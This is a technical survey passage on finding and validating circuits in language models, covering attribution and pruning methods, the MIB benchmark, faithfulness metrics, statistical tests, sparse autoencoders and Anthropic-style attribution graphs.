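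Newer work has improved accuracy and convenience more than scale. The largest model Zhang and Wang tested has 9 billion parameters, fewer than the 13 billion that Edge Pruning reached two years earlier. Both are much smaller than the largest AI companies' models. Zhang and Wang's one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They estimate that integrated gradients with a separate path for each head would take about 25 GPU-days. EAP-IG avoids that extra computation by blending the inputs once for all edges.

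Other recent methods change the search itself. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines attribution with pruning, as Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested. *Beyond Patching* (2026) rewords each prompt in several ways, looks for gradient patterns shared across the rewordings, and uses those patterns to rank heads and parts of MLP layers.

*MechRL* (2026) makes the most ambitious change. It points out that every earlier method starts from nothing for each new behaviour, and instead uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a program to remove edges one at a time, with a reward for circuits that stay faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the program found circuits for new ones without a fresh search. A short extra round of training on a new behaviour gave far smaller circuits than training from scratch. If this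 holds up on large models, most of the work of a search would be done only once.

### From a located circuit to an explanation

These methods all locate a circuit without explaining what its parts do. They output a list of heads, MLP layers and edges, sometimes with a score for each. In the indirect-object circuit, path patching showed that head 9.9 matters, but Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to learn that it copies names. Conmy and colleagues leave this work to the researcher, who has to form and test a hypothesis about each component.

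A good search can still find parts of a model that people would not have thought to check. Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit ran through an MLP layer at the word "is", which carries no information about gender by itself. They then examined the attention patterns and patched the intermediate steps by hand to confirm that information about the name takes this route.

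Such follow-up is difficult for larger circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues studied a small region of their CodeLlama circuits, formed a conjecture about it, and left the rest for future work. Even a thousand edges, out of 3.9 million, are a lot for a person to explain one at a time. Barez and colleagues also point out that a head or MLP layer is rarely understandable by itself, which is one reason some researchers build circuits from smaller, learned features instead.

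## Checking whether a discovered circuit is right

A search program returns a circuit even if it has not found the mechanism behind a behaviour, so researchers have to test the result separately. Most tests build on faithfulness, completeness and minimality, three criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to their indirect-object circuit.

### Three criteria and a score

Let *F*(*X*) be the average score on a task, such as the logit difference, when the components in *X* work normally and the researcher ablates everything else. *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, *K* is any set of components in *C*, and ∖ means "without".

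- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The circuit alone does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*M*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is small for every *K*. The circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same components.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*}))| is large. Each component makes a difference, at least once certain others are gone.

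The set *K* accounts for backup components, such as the heads that take over the copying when GPT-2 small loses its name movers. A circuit that includes the name movers but not these backups could be perfectly faithful. But when the name movers are removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer copy the name and its score collapses, while the model's score barely changes. That gap shows that the circuit is incomplete. Backups also explain the wording of minimality. Removing one backup head from an intact circuit changes almost nothing, so the head looks superfluous until the name movers are gone.

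Checking the two stricter criteria in full takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ possible sets *K*, about 67 million, so researchers try only some of them. Many papers use simpler substitutes. They remove the whole circuit to see whether the model can still do the task, and they report the circuit's size as a share of all edges.

Faithfulness is also easier to compare across tasks as a proportion. If *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated, the normalised score is

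*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)).

Suppose the full model gives the right answer a logit 3 higher than the wrong one. Ablating everything, using values from a prompt where the other answer is correct, lowers the difference to −1. If the circuit's difference is 2, then *f* = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference lost to ablation. A circuit with a difference of 4 scores 1.25 because its difference is larger than the full model's.

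### A shared benchmark

For years most papers tested circuits on their own prompts with their own formulas, and Barez and colleagues still describe the field's standards as evolving. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives everyone the same tasks, altered prompts and scores. It has four tasks:

- indirect-object sentences
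- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, in an easy and a hard set

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where B stands for billion parameters. Each model is tested only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

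A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that its score doesn't depend on one lucky threshold. Mueller and colleagues plot each circuit's *f* against its size and compute two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so methods score well by finding the parts that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1. Zero is best, and a circuit that outperforms the model also counts as an error, so CMD is the better score for someone who wants to know how the model works. The best CPR for indirect-object sentences in Gemma-2 was 3.20, which means that, on average, the circuits raised the logit difference above the fully ablated model's by about three times as much as the full model did.

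The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how well each method separates the edges of a known indirect-object circuit from the other edges in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | CMD, indirect object, GPT-2 | CMD, indirect object, Qwen | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
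| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version Hanna and colleagues introduced, had the best average over both scores and all tasks. Blending each layer's activations instead gave similar CMD scores but took longer. Patching every edge separately measures true effects, which the other methods only estimate, but it did badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and because the effect of cutting one edge is a poor guide to the effect of cutting many together. The last column shows that the method with the best average score was not the best at finding the true edges, which is a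 reason for caution about faithfulness scores in general.

Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits, because the size axis is linear. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.035, close to the best scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, more than most people would want to explain. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a small circuit.

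In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a run of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the indirect-object task, averaging raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. The team tested the combination only on these two models, the smallest in the benchmark.

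A second team noticed that some edges help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. It recomputed the scores on many resamples and dropped the edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved part of each circuit for edges with positive scores. Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD scores, but it never beat the best earlier method by more than 0.01. On multiple choice in Llama, it did worse than plain EAP, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. They conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on which score is used. They did not compare running times.

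Another track of the benchmark tests methods that locate a single variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. A method trained to find a named variable did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned features, did no better than the layer's raw activations. In the competition, more flexible non-linear methods scored even higher, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model.

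### Models with a known circuit

No one knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so researchers have to use faithfulness as a proxy for correctness. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling transformers from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformers can compute. It turns operations on one position into MLP layers, and operations that gather information across positions into attention heads.

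One example is a program that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are *x*. The first MLP layer marks each position with 1 if it holds an *x* and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input *x a x x*, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The first layer's head and the second MLP layer do nothing, so a search that includes them in the circuit is wrong.

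Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, and a method might succeed on them for that reason alone. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that the training aligns each transformer with its compiled circuit. The training procedure replaces a component's value with its value from another input. The output must then change exactly as it would if the corresponding variable in the RASP program were swapped. Swapping the value of a component outside the circuit must not change the output. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers, and the circuit stays in the components the compiler assigned to it.

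On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, an older method that learns masks, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG's. But the models are tiny, and each has only one circuit. The circuits in the 84 models that Khan and colleagues used have about two components on average. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will.

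Even a compiled model does not have a single correct circuit, because which edges belong to the circuit depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the edge from the input directly to the averaging head in the fraction program. That edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge is not part of the circuit under that method, but replacing it with zeros removes the information and makes the edge essential.

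Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched with values from other inputs, and ACDC appeared to do badly. Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, and let the other two methods ablate edges instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, so the earlier failure came from the comparison and not from the search.

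### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score, and no two of seven earlier studies made all six the same way. Researchers choose the units of the graph, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what value to substitute for the ablated activations, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in an altered one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

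The score for the indirect-object circuit depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues got 87% by ablating whole heads, using average values and treating each token position separately. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, while ablating at every position or using values from a single altered prompt instead of averages lowered it. Ablating edges at specific positions, the setting closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

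The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's average divided by the model's is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. But dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real task, some single prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The average of 87% therefore came partly from errors in opposite directions, and the circuit did not match the model on many individual sentences. Reporting the spread over prompts along with the average would reveal these mismatches.

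Different ablations test a circuit on different tasks. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps everything those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes this shared information too, so the circuit must also contain whatever makes the model expect a name. Neither circuit is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless you know which ablation produced it. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges, and describing the procedure exactly.

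### Different prompts, different circuits

Researchers often find different circuits when they change the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether this means that the model uses different mechanisms, using a task where the rule never changes. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue it with D. The real prompts contain five random words, the target, ten other words, and then the first five again. Only the frequency of the words in the training data varies, with four bands from rare to common and a control condition that mixes them. ACDC, run three times on fresh prompts for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

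The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. Those for rare words were bigger in the four larger models, and in every model circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But the differences between bands were small compared with the differences between repeated runs. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges, against 36.6% for two from different bands.

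Four further results suggest that the mechanism was the same throughout:

- **Edges found for only one band helped everywhere.** Added to the edges that all conditions shared, they improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- **Most of the work was shared.** In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits.
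- **Repeated runs were interchangeable.** A circuit from one run was as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs.
- **Activations were interchangeable.** In the four larger models, replacing the activations at the last position with those from a prompt in another band made the model give that other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band worked equally well.

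The study includes a positive control to check that its test can detect a difference when one exists. Small transformers learned two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table, and the first token of the prompt indicated which to use. In six of these models, direct ablation had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the study's test detected the difference in all six. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule.

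So different circuits do not by themselves imply different mechanisms. Where a model has redundant routes to the same answer, small incidental differences in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. Repeating part of the study on subject-verb agreement gave broadly the same result. The conclusion applies only to edges between components, because the study did not test for differences at single token positions or among features inside a component. The results suggest extracting a circuit several times, keeping the edges that recur in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that they differ. This takes a lot of compute with ACDC, since the full extraction for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours on models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

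Many evaluations keep *all* outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. The study also measured how much this shortcut inflates a circuit's accuracy. In the largest model, the edges shared by all conditions reached an accuracy of only about 0.12 when tested alone, and the shortcut raised that by 0.85.

One comparison in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to contradict the benchmark results. In models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy when they were the same size as ACDC's, which kept 79% to 99%. To reach even half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC's circuits contained. The paper attributes this to EAP-IG scoring each edge independently, which can select high-scoring edges that do not connect into a working circuit.

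These results conflict less than they appear to, because Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC and their scores depend mostly on large circuits, whereas ACDC's circuits here had roughly 3% to 12% of the models' edges. Accuracy is also a stricter measure than the logit difference between two answers, because the correct token must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The comparison covers only one copying task, but it weakens the case for relying on EAP-IG alone to find a small circuit that works.

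### Statistical tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what a mediocre circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests. Three of them are deliberately strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
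- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** cutting any edge of the circuit should matter more than cutting an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and cut edges from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, a task similar to the copying task above.

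| Circuit | Outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | always equal | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of prompts | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

(For the Python documentation circuit, the main text reports a pass on minimality, but an appendix finds that fewer than half of the edges matter more than irrelevant ones.)

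The circuits still have some value despite these failures. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones of various sizes. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. But about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Passing results also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they fail to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

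These tests take little compute on small models. The software evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card, though the minimality test used 10,000 random edges for each GPT-2 circuit. The largest model tested was GPT-2 small. The number of random samples need not grow with the model, but each sample requires running the model on the whole set of prompts, and the minimality test must examine every edge in the circuit. That test also corrects for the number of edges tested, so larger circuits need stronger evidence against each edge.

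### Proofs of performance

All the checks so far rely on samples of prompts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A good explanation should give a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this approach can grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced.

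The network has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. It receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They trained 151 such networks, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
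|---|---|---|
| Run all 64⁴ inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check each path through the network separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of each path as well | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The results for these sequences limit how badly the network can do on the rest. The third proof replaces the checks on each path with the explanation of what that path does. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the most harmful value that the missing part could take. The guarantee falls because of this step, which is a kind of worst-case ablation. Other proofs of about the same length gave guarantees from almost nothing to 68%, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better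 guarantees.

Running every input quickly becomes impossible as the list gets longer, since each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64. The work for the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size but only the square of the list's length. For a vocabulary like GPT-2's, with about 50,000 tokens, that cube is more than 10¹⁴, and a language model has many layers instead of one. Gross and colleagues identify a harder problem in the parts of a network that look like noise. If no one knows how the noise in one component combines with the noise in the next, the proof must allow for the worst case at every step. These worst cases compound until the proof guarantees nothing useful, even when the actual noise is small.

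## Tracing computation through learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers are hard to explain because each does many jobs. Splitting an MLP layer into its neurons often doesn't help, since many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit in a small language model that seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and, more strongly, to tokens with capital letters or numbers. Learning that such a unit matters for a behaviour does little to explain the behaviour.

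The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern of values across many neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the neurons' values are (1, 0). A later layer reads off a concept by multiplying these values by the matching entries of its direction and adding the products. This gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so all three readings are correct. When the first two concepts are present together, the neurons' values add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both concepts read as only 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when few concepts occur at once. The first neuron's value changes with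 all three concepts, so it appears polysemantic when studied alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations *x* of one layer as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Each *v* is the fixed direction of one feature, and the matching *f* is how active that feature is on the current input. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and the error *ε* is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The directions together form the dictionary. One matrix followed by ReLU computes the *f* values from *x*, and training adjusts this matrix, the directions and the constants to minimise

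‖*x̂* − *x*‖ + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

where *x̂* is the reconstruction, the sum above without *ε*. The first term is the size of the error and the second is a sparsity penalty. The dictionary has far more directions than *x* has entries, so countless combinations could reproduce *x*, and the penalty favours those that use few features. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active but increases the error. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

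Marks and colleagues trained such networks on the language model Pythia-70M, using about 2 billion tokens of text for each. Each dictionary had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of entries in an activation vector. The errors contained roughly 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Even with errors this small, replacing the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer.

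### Circuits made of features

To find a circuit, Marks and colleagues insert the equation for *x* into the model at every layer. The activations stay the same because the equation includes the error, but each feature now has its own gradient. They can then estimate every feature's effect with attribution patching or, more accurately, with gradients averaged over ten points between the activations on the two prompts. They keep the features and error terms whose effects exceed a threshold as the circuit's nodes, and use a similar estimate to select its edges.

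They tested this on subject-verb agreement, including sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant noun. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison is biased in favour of features, because some of the nodes are error terms, each of which contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. Without the error terms for the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

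The features were also easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, machine-learning researchers gave random neurons an average interpretability rating of 33, random features 53, and the most important features in an agreement circuit 62. With these features, Marks and colleagues could describe how the model handles the athlete sentence. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the intervening clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. However, the circuit they annotated has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this account covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

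Better evidence for the labels comes from an experiment that relied on them. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer just as accurately as profession did. They then inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses rose from 62% to 88%. Retraining the classifier's last step raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. They abandoned the same procedure for neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

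### Behaviours that no one chose

All these searches start with a person who picks a behaviour and collects examples of it. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that starts from ordinary text:

1. **Collect predictions.** Keep places in the text where the model gives the correct next token a high probability (above about 90% or 74%, depending on the experiment). Discard those where the last token and its successor already appeared together earlier, because simple copying would otherwise dominate.
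2. **Describe the model's state.** Represent each prediction by a list of numbers. One version uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, compressed to 30,000 numbers. Others use activations or estimated effects.
3. **Group similar predictions.** A clustering program sorts up to 100,000 of them by their lists, on the assumption that similar lists indicate a similar mechanism.
4. **Find a circuit for each group.** With no altered prompts available, the search estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero. The metric is the negative log probability of the correct token.

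The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, including one for a group of numbered sequences, such as chapter headings. This circuit combined features that increase numbers in general with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern containing a "3" to predict "4". In another group, the next token was always "to", and the circuit contained two mechanisms for what looked like one behaviour: one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for phrases with an object, as in "They asked us to".

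This may be the most useful part of the work for progress measures, since it gives a list of behaviours to track that nobody had to name in advance. But the list contains only what the trained model already predicts well, so it cannot include an ability that has not yet formed. Marks and colleagues annotated only a few of the circuits and describe evaluating the groups and circuits as an open problem.

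### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the next layer computes with them. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through all the layer's neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function, so the effect varies with the input. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons with features. It takes the MLP layer's input and learns to approximate the layer's output using a few active features, so the path from one transcoder's features to the next transcoder's contains no MLP neurons.

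Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer *ℓ* is therefore a sum over all layers up to *ℓ*:

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = *W*(1→*ℓ*)*a*(1) + *W*(2→*ℓ*)*a*(2) + … + *W*(*ℓ*→*ℓ*)*a*(*ℓ*)

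Here *a*(1) lists the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and *W*(1→*ℓ*) holds the directions they write at layer *ℓ*. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strong activations, so it discourages a feature from being active more than it discourages a high activation.

A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations than separate transcoders for each layer because its features can write to many layers. When a model repeats and strengthens a piece of information layer after layer, separate transcoders need a new feature each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder represented the same information with features in the first layer.

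The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. On average, 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. With all its MLP layers replaced, the research model still gave the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones.

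### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that matches the model half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt.

1. **Record the original run.** Store the attention patterns, the factors that normalise the activations, and the output of every MLP layer.
2. **Correct the replacement.** Run the transcoder on the same prompt with the stored attention patterns and normalisation factors. At each layer and position, add the difference between its output and the original output. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original answer.
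3. **Draw the nodes.** There is one node for each active feature, input token, correction (an error node) and likely output token.
4. **Compute the edges.** With attention fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is *s*'s activation times a weight. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature. It then contributes 0.8, and all such contributions add up to the value that decides whether the "Texas" feature becomes active.
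5. **Prune the graph.** Keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, counting both direct and indirect paths. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
6. **Label and group the features.** A person reads text that activates each feature, gives it a name, and combines features that play the same role in the prompt into a supernode.
7. **Test the result.** Suppress or strengthen a supernode in the original model and check whether the other supernodes and the answer change as the graph predicts.

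To account for indirect paths in step 5, the program makes every edge positive and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix of edge weights, *A*² contains the influence of two-step paths and *A*³ that of three-step paths. The sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, so the program can cover paths of every length with one matrix inversion.

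### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then jointly activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

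Experiments on the original model support the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model then output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output answers that were not capitals. In the clearest test, Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the "Texas" features, and the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required a stronger intervention.

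### How much a graph explains

The Dallas example is a success, but Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say their accounts capture a small part of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation remains in the error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence that can be traced from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. For one example prompt, the graph from the research model's largest cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while the graph from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. These graphs were unpruned, and pruning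 lowers the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

Reading a graph also takes time. Anthropic estimated that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. The transcoder must also be trained first, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

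Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "essentially useless" when attention does most of the computation.

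Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally active when it is asked a question, but familiar names suppress them. To explain a confident wrong answer, we need to know why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but they had to know what to look for.

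### When features split, vanish or change

A feature does not always correspond to the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it got worse as the dictionary of features grew. In feature absorption, a specific feature is active in place of a general one in some cases, so the general feature can end up representing "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A smaller dictionary may reduce splitting, but it also captures less of the computation.

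In practice, researchers group narrow features into a supernode that represents the broader concept. But the grouping takes a lot of work, and the result depends on who does it. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods and found none that covered all their cases. They expect a better solution to come from dictionaries that contain both general and specific features.

Barez and colleagues also list instability across random seeds as a problem with sparse autoencoders. If two training runs on the same model produce different features, researchers cannot assume that either dictionary is the model's own set of concepts. An intervention such as the California swap is still informative because it tests whether a group of features has the predicted effect on the original model, but it does not show that the group is the only correct way to divide up the computation.

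### Whether the replacement computes in the same way

The correction in step 2 forces the replacement to give the right answer on one prompt, but the replacement may still compute that answer differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the replacement and the original model and comparing the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about pairs of features were more accurate. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

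In the Copenhagen example, the graph from separate transcoders shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder compresses such an exchange into single features, so its graph cannot show the exchange even if it happens in the original model.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a partly understood mechanism, the one GPT-2 small uses for the Greater-Than task. In the circuit that researchers had found by hand, neurons promote years later than the one in the prompt, so their effect depends on that year. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features and matched the model's next token 59% of the time. Goodfire found features that clearly related to larger numbers, but several lacked this dependence on the prompt. One promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year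 was, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder may therefore have replaced a general comparison with a collection of special cases. This evidence is not conclusive, because Goodfire measured each feature's effect separately and selected the features using a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711.

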